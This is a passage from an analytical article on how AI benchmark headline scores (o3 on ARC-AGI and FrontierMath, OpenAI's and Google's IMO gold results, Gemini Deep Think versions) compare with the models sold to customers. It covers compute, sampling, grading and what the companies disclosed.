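- Testing the released o3 before its chat and product tuning, and a text-only version trained in the same way, would separate the effects of tuning and image input.

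Only the first of these is possible without OpenAI's help. Even if one attempt cost $0.50 at the June price, six samples on each of 100 tasks would have cost $300, and 1,024 samples on each would have cost $51,200. Outsiders could do this on the public evaluation tasks, where o3-preview also has scores, but they would have to guess OpenAI's undisclosed selection rule. They also would not know exactly what a single request to o3 involves. ARC Prize noted in April that systems writing a single chain of thought usually levelled off at around 30%, and speculated that o3 might use some advanced form of sampling internally.

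### The 37 tasks that o3-high returned

The 60.8% for o3-high replaced an earlier result that was easy to misread. When ARC Prize first tried the high setting in April, the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 semi-private tasks and mostly failed to respond or timed out on the rest. It was right on 82% of those it returned, or about 30 tasks. The score on the full set depends on the 63 missing tasks:

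If all 63 were wrong: 30 / 100 = 30%

If all 63 were right: (30 + 63) / 100 = 93%

ARC Prize usually marks missing answers as incorrect on its leaderboard, which would have given o3-high about 30%, below the same model's 41% at the low setting. Using the 82% instead would have placed it above the six-sample o3-preview. ARC Prize kept the run off the leaderboard, published the partial figures for transparency and asked people not to report them as scores.

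The 37 tasks that o3-high returned were mostly the easier ones of the 100, because a time limit cuts off the longest attempts and a model generally reasons for longer on problems it finds hard. ARC Prize found that the answers that came back first were more often correct, and that incorrect answers tended to use more tokens. It also found that the models had been less likely to solve the missing tasks at lower settings. ARC Prize therefore expected the score to fall in a fuller test.

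The June result supports this. If o3-high again solved about 30 of the original 37 tasks, it must have solved about 31 of the other 63, or just under half, to reach 60.8% overall. o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released with o3, shows the same pattern. At its high setting, it returned answers for 29 tasks in April, with 89% correct, and scored 58.7% on the full set in June. By the same calculation, it solved about 46% of the other 71 tasks.

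Part of the failure came from the harness, the software that gives a model the benchmark's tasks and collects its answers. ARC Prize explained in June that its harness used only synchronous requests, which keep the connection open until the model finishes, and that these kept timing out at higher reasoning limits. OpenAI had started to offer a background mode for long requests. The number of tasks returned in April therefore reflected the connection as much as o3 itself. However, ordinary customers using the default settings would have had the same timeouts.

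The partial run also led The Decoder to conclude prematurely that higher reasoning effort often only raises the cost. ARC Prize had compared the medium and high settings on tasks that both had solved, and found that o3-high used more tokens to reach the same answers. Because that comparison left out tasks that only one setting solved, it couldn't show an improvement in accuracy. On the full set, the high setting scored 7.8 points more than the medium one, although the seven missing answers at the medium setting could account for most of that difference.

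### o3 on FrontierMath

The two versions of o3 also scored very differently on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it claimed a score of 25.2%, as The Decoder reported. Epoch AI tested the released model and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025.

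Several explanations for the gap were available almost at once. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, had said in December that o3 got more than 25% with aggressive test-time compute settings, according to Dataconomy (2025). OpenAI's published December results also included a lower score, which was consistent with what Epoch AI later found. The higher score was the headline figure, but a reader who noticed both could have predicted the released model's performance fairly well.

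Epoch AI also pointed out that the problems might differ. BusinessGhana quotes it comparing the 180 problems in the November 2024 version of the benchmark with the 290 in the February 2025 version. A different set of problems can't easily explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the larger set contains all of the earlier 180, and all 29 correct answers were to those problems, o3 would have scored 16% on the earlier version. The remaining nine points would need another cause, such as more computation, a different prompt or set of tools, or a different model, which OpenAI had by then confirmed.

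This comparison is looser than the one on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize ran both versions of o3 on the same 100 tasks, whereas OpenAI produced the first FrontierMath score and Epoch AI the second, each with its own test setup. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI said in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. Epoch AI also acknowledged that it had at first been unclear about OpenAI's access to and ownership of the data. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but it is a reason to give more weight to a test that the developer did not run.

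The released o3 scored lower on both ARC-AGI and FrontierMath than the December announcement had led customers to expect, so the gap was not limited to ARC puzzles. In both cases, OpenAI had changed the model and the amount of computation together. Training on ARC tasks is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since practice with coloured grids should hardly help with advanced mathematics.

### From $4,560 to $0.52 per task

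Later models matched o3-preview's ARC-AGI-1 scores at much lower prices. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% in November 2025 for $0.493 per task, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post tracking the benchmark's results. The six-sample o3-preview run cost about 53 times as much per task at the price ARC Prize now uses. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview scored 87.5%, the same as the larger o3-preview run. The post lists a presumed cost of $44.26 per task, about one hundredth of the larger run's $4,560.

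In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per task. That is 10.5 points higher than the 1,024-sample run, which cost about 8,800 times as much per task. The ratio is about 6,500 if the run is priced at the o1 rates ARC Prize used first, and about 65,000 at o1-pro rates.

*OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly compares the cost of running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the roughly $4,500 per task that a score of 88% had cost a year earlier. It describes the change as a gain in computational efficiency. That is reasonable for the industry as a whole, because a buyer can now get the same score for far less, but it doesn't mean that anyone found a cheaper way to run o3-preview. The newer scores come from different weights, which companies spent more money to train, and the price per task doesn't show most of that spending.

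Prices can also fall while the model stays the same. In April 2025 the released o3 cost $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 task at the medium setting, but in June it cost $0.834 at the high setting. A higher setting normally uses more tokens, so the cost probably fell because OpenAI lowered the price per token.

The released o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost almost the same per task, $0.50 and $0.52, yet scored 60.8% and 98%. Gemini's score shows what a different model could do at about that price. It doesn't show what the released o3 could have done, either at $0.50 or with 1,024 samples. The 87.5% score still doesn't describe the o3 that people could buy in 2025.

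The December result holds up much better as a forecast for the field. In ARC Prize's announcement, François Chollet expected the ratio of cost to performance to improve dramatically over the following months and years, and advised readers to plan for these abilities to become competitive with human work fairly soon. Gemini 3.1 Pro does a task on the test for about a tenth of the roughly $5 that ARC Prize paid people.

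Some of the improvement may be specific to the test. The grids are written with the digits 0 to 9, but any other ten symbols would describe them just as well. In a preliminary experiment for a later version of their paper, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with punctuation marks and other symbols and tested GPT-5.2 on the public evaluation tasks. Its ARC-AGI-1 scores in two runs fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. They concluded that models such as GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the usual digits through training on ARC tasks. But a model that had never trained on the benchmark could show a similar drop if it read strings of symbols less accurately than digits. Nobody has published the same experiment for o3-preview or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 87.5% and 98% would remain if the symbols were changed.

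By October 2026, AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* (2026), a list of published scores, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 98.5%. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is equivalent to half a task out of 100. ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the strongest models by accuracy, though it can still show differences in cost.

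## OpenAI's unreleased model at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

ARC Prize could compare o3-preview with the o3 that OpenAI later released, but OpenAI's next famous high-compute result came from a model it did not put on sale. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI research scientist Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that month's IMO, earning 35 of 42 points. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the announcement in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). Wei said the model had followed the rules for human contestants. He said it had worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and had written its proofs in ordinary language.

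The model's score of 35 was exactly the cutoff for gold. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* (Marcus and Davis, 2025) reports that 72 of the 630 contestants won gold and only 26 of them scored above 35, so most gold medalists had the same score as the model. The best public model in a test by the evaluation site MathArena had scored 13 points on the same problems, according to *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (The Decoder, 2025).

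So many entrants tied at 35 partly because of the problems. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the 2025 exam had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. Only six contestants got full marks on it. A system that could solve the first five problems but not the sixth would score 35 whether it could solve those five barely or comfortably, so the score is a coarse measure of the model's ability.

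### Who graded the proofs

OpenAI arranged its own grading. In Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said the company had hired former IMO medalists from outside. Three of them graded each proof, and all three had to agree. Wei had also checked the proofs by hand, but his colleagues Noam Brown and Sheryl Hsu said the mathematics was too advanced for them to grade.

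IMO coordinators graded the proofs from Google, which also scored 35, and Google DeepMind (2025) published a confirmation from the IMO's president. OpenAI had not joined that arrangement. Brown said that about two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and Brown said nobody had offered it that option.

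A grader at the contest wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that any claim of "officially graded" AI solutions was a misrepresentation at best. The grader argued that asking a few individual coordinators to check some proofs is very different from submitting the proofs through channels that all the responsible officials have endorsed. Google's graders were still independent of the company in a way that OpenAI's were not, and a single lost point would have put OpenAI's model below the gold cutoff.

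OpenAI published the proofs, so mathematicians could check them without trusting the hired graders. Marcus and Davis accepted all five as correct, though they found three significantly worse than Google's. For a geometry problem, OpenAI's model turned the whole figure into equations and worked through more than 300 lines of algebra. Brown said the team could have had ChatGPT rewrite the proofs more readably but posted the originals for transparency. The score of 35 points therefore seems fairly reliable, but a finished proof doesn't show how many other attempts a system made before producing it.

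### What the team disclosed

Wei and Brown described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, trained with new reinforcement-learning methods for tasks whose results are hard to check. A program can check an AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, against the answer key. A proof runs to several pages and needs an expert reader, so it is much harder to reward a model for writing a good one. The three-person core team spent about two months on the final stage of the work and relied on training and computing systems that others at OpenAI had built.

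The model had some special practice in mathematics, although it was described as "general-purpose". The Decoder reported that Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said it had received "very little IMO-specific work". *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a commentary on the two results, reproduces a statement in which Brown said that the preceding months had included collecting and training on high-quality mathematical data. One participant in the forum discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) doubted that the methods would carry over to other fields. He argued that proofs can in principle be translated into a formal language and checked mechanically, so success on them may not show that the training works where no such check exists.

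The team was less exact about reasoning time. The often-repeated figure of 100 minutes began as Wei's estimate of how long top human contestants need for an IMO problem, compared with about ten minutes for an AIME problem. The host of the Sequoia Capital interview then applied it to the model. Brown didn't object, and he described an hour and a half of thinking as short enough to test easily, but elsewhere he said only that the model "thinks for hours". He also recalled that the team entered the first day's problems at about one in the morning and expected to wait four and a half hours for the output. That would average 90 minutes per problem if the system worked on the three in sequence, but each could have taken the full four and a half hours if it worked on them simultaneously.

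When asked about multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model work on one task, Brown said the result had involved scaling up parallel computation as well as longer reasoning, and that there was "a multi-agent component to that". He said the team probably couldn't go into much detail about the techniques, but he described them as general ones that OpenAI had used or planned to use in other systems.

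According to Hsu, the team "threw a lot of compute" at problem 6 and the model returned "No answer". Wei said the model "knew" that it had no correct solution. In a system that runs many attempts, this could happen in at least two ways. The model might have reported failure in every attempt, or a verifier might have rejected every candidate proof. Hsu recalled seeing the model often write "No progress" and "Hard" during the run, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out a verifier.

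The model may have missed a point by returning nothing on problem 6. Marcus and Davis report that 45 contestants got one point on the problem and another ten got between two and five, and the IMO doesn't deduct points for a wrong attempt. An extra point would not have changed the medal. A mathematician using such a model on an unsolved problem is much better off with no answer than with a convincing but false proof, which might take hours to refute. Professors had complained to Brown about such proofs from earlier reasoning models.

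### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts ran in parallel, whether they shared partial results, or how the submitted proofs were selected. It also gave no token count or cost. Soon after the announcement, Marcus and Davis asked about the training and the cost per problem, and The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025) noted that OpenAI had kept such details private.

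The time limit gives almost no information about the missing amounts. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrote 100 tokens per second at o1's price of $60 per million tokens. One chain of thought running for a full session would contain about 1.6 million tokens and cost about $97. A thousand chains running in parallel would finish in the same four and a half hours and cost about $97,000. Both runs would satisfy every rule Wei listed.

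### Tao's objection

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medalist, raised this problem in a series of posts in July 2025. He argued that it is misleading to treat a task as simply within or beyond the reach of current AI, because a tool's capability varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets, and with how people report the results.

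He illustrated this with a human team. Each country sends six students to the IMO with a team leader, often a professional mathematician. Tao then imagined seven changes to the format. In every case the students would still write the solutions, but he thought a team that might not reliably earn bronze under the normal rules could reliably earn gold under some of the altered ones. OpenAI's account covers his seven changes unevenly:

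| Tao's change to the format | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Students get days per problem, or a machine that speeds up time for them | Two sessions of 4.5 hours, but an unknown amount of parallel computation |
| The leader rewrites the problems in an easier form | The model read the official statements |
| Students may use calculators, proof software, textbooks or the internet | No tools, internet or retrieval of documents |
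| All six students work on one problem and share their progress | "A multi-agent component", with no details |
| The leader suggests approaches and steers students away from dead ends | The same rules as for contestants, but no published prompts |
| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | Selection rule not disclosed |
| The leader withdraws the team silently if nobody succeeds | OpenAI reported the failure on problem 6, but might not have announced a poor overall result |

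OpenAI clearly ruled out rewritten problems and outside tools. It said least about teamwork and choosing among attempts, both of which parallel computation makes easy. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* similarly compares a model that uses best-of-N to several students who work separately and then hand in only their strongest solution. OpenAI has not confirmed that it used best-of-N, so the comparison may not apply to its system.

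Choosing the best of several attempts could by itself raise a score considerably, as a hypothetical team of six students shows. Each student has a 40% chance of solving any of the first five problems and no chance on the sixth, with no partial credit. One student working alone would average 14 points, less than the 19 needed for bronze in 2025, and would solve all five about 1% of the time. Suppose a leader who always recognises a correct solution then picks the best one for each problem. The chance that at least one of the six students solves a given problem among the first five is 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95%, so the team would average about 33 points and would reach 35 about 79% of the time. Real attempts are less independent than this, since students from one team tend to get stuck in the same places, as do samples from one model.

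Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and contestants, unless someone other than the competing teams controls the test method. He said he wouldn't comment on self-reported results if the team hadn't disclosed its method before the competition. Marcus and Davis took this as a refusal to acknowledge OpenAI's result, but Tao later added that his remarks were not about any single result.

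*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's points but gives them less weight. It argues that AI systems really can run many processes at once, so there is no reason to forbid it. It also argues that almost all high-school students would still score zero with most of Tao's aids, so the format matters mainly when comparing systems that are already strong.

That is a good reply to the claim that extra attempts alone could turn a weak model into an IMO medalist, but it doesn't help much in deciding what OpenAI's weights could do in one attempt. In the example above, the student who scores 14 points and the team that scores 33 have the same mathematical ability, but the difference would matter a great deal to a customer who could afford only one attempt.

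### GPT-5 and the programming finals

Wei said in his July announcement that OpenAI would release GPT-5 soon but didn't plan to release anything with the experimental model's level of mathematical ability for several months. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 was unrelated to the IMO model. Tworek thought a public release might be possible by the end of 2025, and Brown said OpenAI wanted to give mathematicians access but was still working out how.

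GPT-5 came out in August. In September OpenAI entered it and an experimental reasoning model in the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*, the system competed in an official AI track with the same five-hour limit and judging as the human teams. It solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11.

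OpenAI said more about how this system worked. GPT-5 and the experimental model both wrote candidate solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit, according to Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, each on the first submission, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest on the ninth. The contest judge tests each program, so the system could learn that its first eight attempts had failed, whereas IMO contestants get no such feedback.

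The result therefore came partly from a released model. GPT-5 wrote 11 of the 12 winning programs, but the model that selected them was not available to the public, as SiliconANGLE (2025) noted. A customer could have come close to 11 without the selector if GPT-5 wrote only a few candidates per problem and most were correct. If it wrote hundreds and few were correct, much of the score depended on the selector. OpenAI said it had used "no bespoke test-time harness", but using one model to choose among the outputs of two is still part of the inference configuration.

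It is unclear whether the experimental model used at the ICPC was the one from the IMO, or which later products used the IMO methods. Brown said in the interview that the next step was to build the new techniques into OpenAI's models more broadly. Tworek said that the IMO result and ChatGPT agent, a product launched that same week, came from the same reinforcement-learning system, though the agent used an earlier version and an older base model. This link between their training methods doesn't mean that the agent's users got anything close to the IMO configuration.

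OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, published in February 2026, presents attempts by "an internal model" at ten research-level problems that require full proofs. It doesn't connect that model to the Olympiad model from July 2025.

### Perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, two Chinese companies claimed 42 out of 42, the social-media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu) with dots-note-3.0 and Huawei with a system called Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. RedNote said that companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, had to submit within a set time without human intervention, and sent their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. This arrangement met some of Tao's concerns, because the companies no longer chose their own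 graders or deadlines.

The systems remained hard to identify. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) attributed the score to dots-note-3.0, a beta model that RedNote promised to release openly. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) summarises a later, more complicated account from Dots studio, RedNote's model developer. The studio had built an internal harness around a branch of the model, and this system generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The studio published the weights of a different version, without the harness. It had promised a full technical report within a week of the release, but the report had not appeared by 17 August.

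The use of tools also makes the score of 42 harder to compare with the 35 that OpenAI reported for a model that used none. Huawei was even vaguer in its published remarks, praising Celia's "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" across several fields of mathematics.

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, ran his own test and reported four more perfect scores, for systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, the mathematics start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded these runs, while the IMO's organisers graded only the Huawei and RedNote entries. Much of the press treated all six results as equivalent. A model that grades proofs can miss the same gap as the model that wrote them, especially if both come from one company, so Das's scores are weaker evidence that every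 proof was complete.

*DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a post by the coding-tool company Cline, reports what it cost to run public models on the 2026 problems. GLM 5.2 scored 21 points for $2.39, and the much smaller Qwen 3.6 35B A3B scored 16, the human median, for $0.23. Models also graded these proofs, so individual points are uncertain, but the post gives costs, which OpenAI had not done a year earlier.

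## Gemini Deep Think: the gold-medal version and the version sold

Google DeepMind's Gemini solved the same five problems as OpenAI's model at the 2025 IMO and also scored 35 points. Google disclosed more than OpenAI about how it achieved this, and began selling a related model eleven days after announcing the result. Google later published test scores for both versions, so Gemini is the best Olympiad case for comparing a medal-winning system with a product.

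In 2024, two specialised Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points, enough for silver. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025 Google used an "advanced version" of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer and follows several lines of thought at once. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that this version wrote its proofs in ordinary language, directly from the official problem statements, within the 4.5-hour limit.

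### What went into the 35 points

Deep Think uses parallel thinking, which can combine several lines of reasoning before it answers. This can achieve more than picking the best of N finished attempts. If one line proves a useful intermediate result and another shows how to finish the argument from it, the system can join them into a proof that neither line contained. Marcus and Davis noted that Google had published no technical description of Deep Think, so outsiders didn't know how many lines it ran or how it merged them.

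Google also prepared this version for mathematics. It trained the model further with reinforcement learning that drew on more data from multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. It also gave the model "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions" to mathematics problems and added general hints about IMO problems to the model's instructions. A list from DeepMind, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, also includes "more thinking time".

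Some of this resembles the help in Tao's altered Olympiads, where students could consult textbooks or a team leader could suggest approaches. In response to that kind of concern, DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a Deep Think system without the IMO material or IMO-specific instructions could still win gold with the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*.

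If Ramasesh is right, the system didn't need the corpus and hints to win gold on this exam. They could still have made it better at mathematics without raising its score, because the sixth problem was much harder than the rest. Epoch AI judged the other five to be no harder than problems AI systems could already solve.

It is also unclear what "access" to the corpus meant. Gemini might have consulted the solutions while it worked, or Google might have trained it on them. In describing the version it later sold, Google lists such a corpus in nearly the same words under training data, which favours the second reading. If so, the corpus shaped the weights, and removing its influence would require training a separate model, whereas anyone can delete hints from a prompt.

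IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria they used for students. Google's announcement ends by noting that the IMO confirmed the answers as complete and correct, but that its review did not cover the "system, processes, or underlying model". The 35 points therefore have official backing, but readers have to rely on Google's word for the time limit, the absence of tools and everything else about the run.

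### The version released on 1 August

In July Google promised to give "a version of this Deep Think model" to trusted testers and then to subscribers. On 1 August it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its most expensive plan for individuals. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, first announced it as the model that had won the IMO gold medal. He then corrected this, describing the release as a faster "variation" of that model, better suited to everyday use (Willison, 2025).

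According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), the gold-medal model took hours to reason about complex problems, while the new release was faster and reached bronze level on the 2025 IMO in Google's own evaluation. Google shared the gold-medal version with a small group of mathematicians and academics. Subscribers got a fixed number of Deep Think prompts per day. The subscription cost $249.99 a month, according to VentureBeat's *Google releases Olympiad medal-winning Gemini 2.5 Deep Think AI publicly*.

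Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the released version scored 60.7% on the 2025 IMO, or about 25.5 of 42 points. That is 6.5 points above the bronze cutoff and 9.5 below the gold cutoff. Ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, or about 13 points.

The two percentages come from different procedures. Google scored Deep Think on pass@1, meaning one response per problem, but took the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro from MathArena, which had used the best of 32 responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored about half as much, despite this advantage. However, Deep Think follows several lines of reasoning to produce a single response, so it can try a problem more than once even under pass@1.

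Google also paid Epoch AI to evaluate the released version, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* found that this version set records on FrontierMath, scoring 29% on the main tiers and 10% on the hardest. Epoch AI didn't find the 61% on the 2025 IMO very informative, for the same reason it had discounted the gold medals, so it tried two harder problems from the 2024 exam instead. Deep Think failed to solve either one in ten attempts each.

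After ten failures, the true success rate for a single response could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A system with the same weights might therefore have solved these problems if it made hundreds of attempts and could recognise a correct one. The test does show what a subscriber could expect from a few prompts, even though both problems were public before the model's training data ended.

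### The two versions side by side

Google published the best direct comparison three months later. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a set of Olympiad-level tests, and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and both versions of Deep Think on it. The paper calls the medal-winning version Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold).

One part of the benchmark has 400 short-answer problems from past competitions. Experts changed numbers, renamed objects or added irrelevant details so that a model couldn't simply recall a solution. Another part has 60 problems that require complete proofs, which human experts graded from 0 to 7 points. Half of these problems form a basic set and half an advanced set, which is the size of five full IMO papers. IMO medallists wrote 18 of the advanced problems, six are altered versions of 2024 IMO problems, and six come unchanged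 from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Deep Think (IMO Gold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers (400) | 68.2% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| Basic proofs (30) | 55.2% | 83.8% | 89.0% |
| Advanced proofs (30) | 17.6% | 37.6% | 65.7% |
| New problems (18 of the 30) | 15.9% | 31.7% | 61.1% |
| Altered IMO 2024 (6 of the 30) | 7.1% | 40.5% | 76.2% |
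| USAMO 2025 (6 of the 30) | 33.3% | 52.4% | 69.0% |

On the advanced proofs, the gold-medal version earned 138 of 210 points and the released version 79, or an average of 27.6 and 15.8 points per six-problem paper. The gold-medal version did much better on the real 2025 exam, where it scored 35, which fits Epoch AI's view that the 2025 problems were an unusually favourable mix. Its lower average here doesn't imply that it would usually miss gold, because the gold cutoff is also lower in years with harder problems.

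The gold-medal version scored 32 of 42 on six altered problems from the 2024 IMO. An IMO has six problems, so the set should cover the whole exam, including the two problems that the released version failed in Epoch AI's test. The other four are worth at most 28 points, so the gold-medal version must have earned at least four on the altered versions of those two. It therefore made real progress on at least one of them, while the released version solved neither original in ten subscriber prompts.

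### Why the gap is widest on hard proofs

The gold-medal version led the released version by 8.2 points on short answers and by 28.1 on advanced proofs. The gap is smaller on short answers partly because a model can reach a correct one through bad reasoning. Luong and colleagues illustrate this with a problem from the basic proof set that asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x.

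OpenAI's o3 assumed that the function had the form g(x) = ax + b. Substituting this gives a² = a + 20, so a is 5 or −4, and only 5 makes the function increasing. The constant b must be zero, which leaves g(x) = 5x. This answer is correct and would earn full credit on a short-answer test. But o3 never ruled out functions of other forms, which is most of the problem, so its proof would earn few or no points.

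The released Deep Think did something similar in Epoch AI's test. One of the 2024 problems asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the correct answer, three, in four of ten responses, each time with completely wrong reasoning. Luong and colleagues tried to make such guesses harder in their short-answer set, for example by rewriting yes-or-no questions to ask for a number, but correct guesses were still possible.

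Small differences in reliability also compound over the steps of a proof. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time completes the proof 66% of the time, while a model at 91% completes it 39% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that a gap like the one on the advanced set doesn't require a large difference in skill at each step.

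The two versions were only 5.2 points apart on the basic set, so requiring a proof doesn't by itself produce a wide gap. The released version already earned 83.8% there, which left little room for a higher score. The advanced problems also required complete arguments, and they were hard enough to separate the versions.

The two versions' short-answer scores also differed widely in one field, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangements), where the gold-medal version scored 69% and the released version 49%. In number theory they scored 78% and 77%. The two fields had almost the same number of problems at the hardest level, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast.

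### How much weight the comparison can bear

Google built the benchmark and used it to develop the gold-medal system. Luong and colleagues compared human and automatic grading of 170 internal systems from that work on the advanced set. If a company tries many systems on the same 30 problems and keeps the best, part of that system's lead is likely to be luck. Luong and colleagues argue that the gold-medal version had not overfitted, because it did nearly as well on the new problems as on the USAMO ones. This is good evidence against memorised solutions but weaker evidence against lucky selection, because the new problems were in the development set too.

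This concern matters more when comparing Gemini with other companies' models than when comparing the two Gemini versions, because the released version came out of the same project and may have benefited from some of the same choices. The gold-medal version also beat the released version by about 9.5 points on the actual IMO, which was a fresh test for the gold-medal version.

The numbers of problems and runs are also small. Luong and colleagues averaged most models' short-answer scores over eight runs but ran each Deep Think version only once. If the 400 problems are treated as independent draws, the difference between the two versions has a standard error of about three points. The 8.2-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the released version's true lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily be much smaller than the measured 3.6 points.

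On the advanced proofs, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points if each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. Both versions worked on the same problems, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise. The gold-medal version was very probably better at hard proofs, but its true lead could be 15 points or 40.

Google also didn't publish how much computation either version used. The paper gives no token counts, running times or costs, so readers can't work out how much extra computation the 28-point gain took. Subscribers could use search and code execution in the app. If Google's testers left those tools on for the released version, the comparison would have favoured it, and the gap between the models themselves would be larger than the difference in scores.

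### Less computation or different weights

Google called the product a "variation", which leaves open why it was weaker. The released version might have had the same weights as the gold-medal version but run for less time, with fewer lines of reasoning. In that case, it could have reached gold if Google had allowed it hours per problem. Or Google might have changed the weights, perhaps by training a smaller model to imitate the larger one or by tuning the model for everyday requests. Extra hours might then have helped much less. Google could also have both changed the weights and cut the amount of reasoning.

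The released version clearly used less computation, since speed was the main difference Google described. The evidence on whether it had the same weights is mixed. According to the model card, the released version had the same extra reinforcement learning and corpus, which suggests at least a common origin. Google's naming was less consistent. In May it named Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model underlying Deep Think, but in July it wrote only of an "advanced" Gemini (9to5Google, 2025). In September, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) described the subscribers' model as a "lightweight version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which could mean a smaller network or shorter reasoning.

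In another IMO-Bench test, models grade 1,000 existing proofs as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The released version matched the human category 52.5% of the time and the gold-medal version 50.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gold-medal version's errors were slightly smaller on average. The two versions therefore judge proofs about equally well, but they differ greatly in writing hard ones. This may well be because they share most of their mathematical knowledge and differ in how long they search, but extra training in writing proofs could produce the same pattern.

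A chart that Google published in February 2026 supports the simpler explanation, making it more plausible that the released version scored lower only because it used less computation. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) plots the gold-medal version's score on the advanced proofs against the computation it used. The score rose steadily as computation multiplied, so with little enough computation the gold-medal version might have scored about as low as the product's 37.6%. Testing the released version with more computation would settle the question, but only Google could run that test.

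### Later versions and Aletheia

The same chart shows a January 2026 version of Deep Think, which scored higher than the July 2025 version at every level of computation shown and reached about 90% at the highest. The chart therefore shows separate gains from improved weights and from extra computation. Human experts graded all the results. But Google had been working with these 30 problems for months by then, so some of the improvement may be specific to them.

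Luong and Mirrokni also introduced Aletheia, a research system with Deep Think as one component. A generator writes a candidate solution, and a verifier looks for flaws in it. If the verifier finds only small problems, a reviser corrects them and the verifier checks the new draft. If it finds a serious flaw, the generator starts again. The system can also report that it has failed, which saved the researchers from checking bad proofs. It can search the web to avoid inventing references. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the design as using extra computation during reasoning for repeated rounds of thinking, verifying and correcting.

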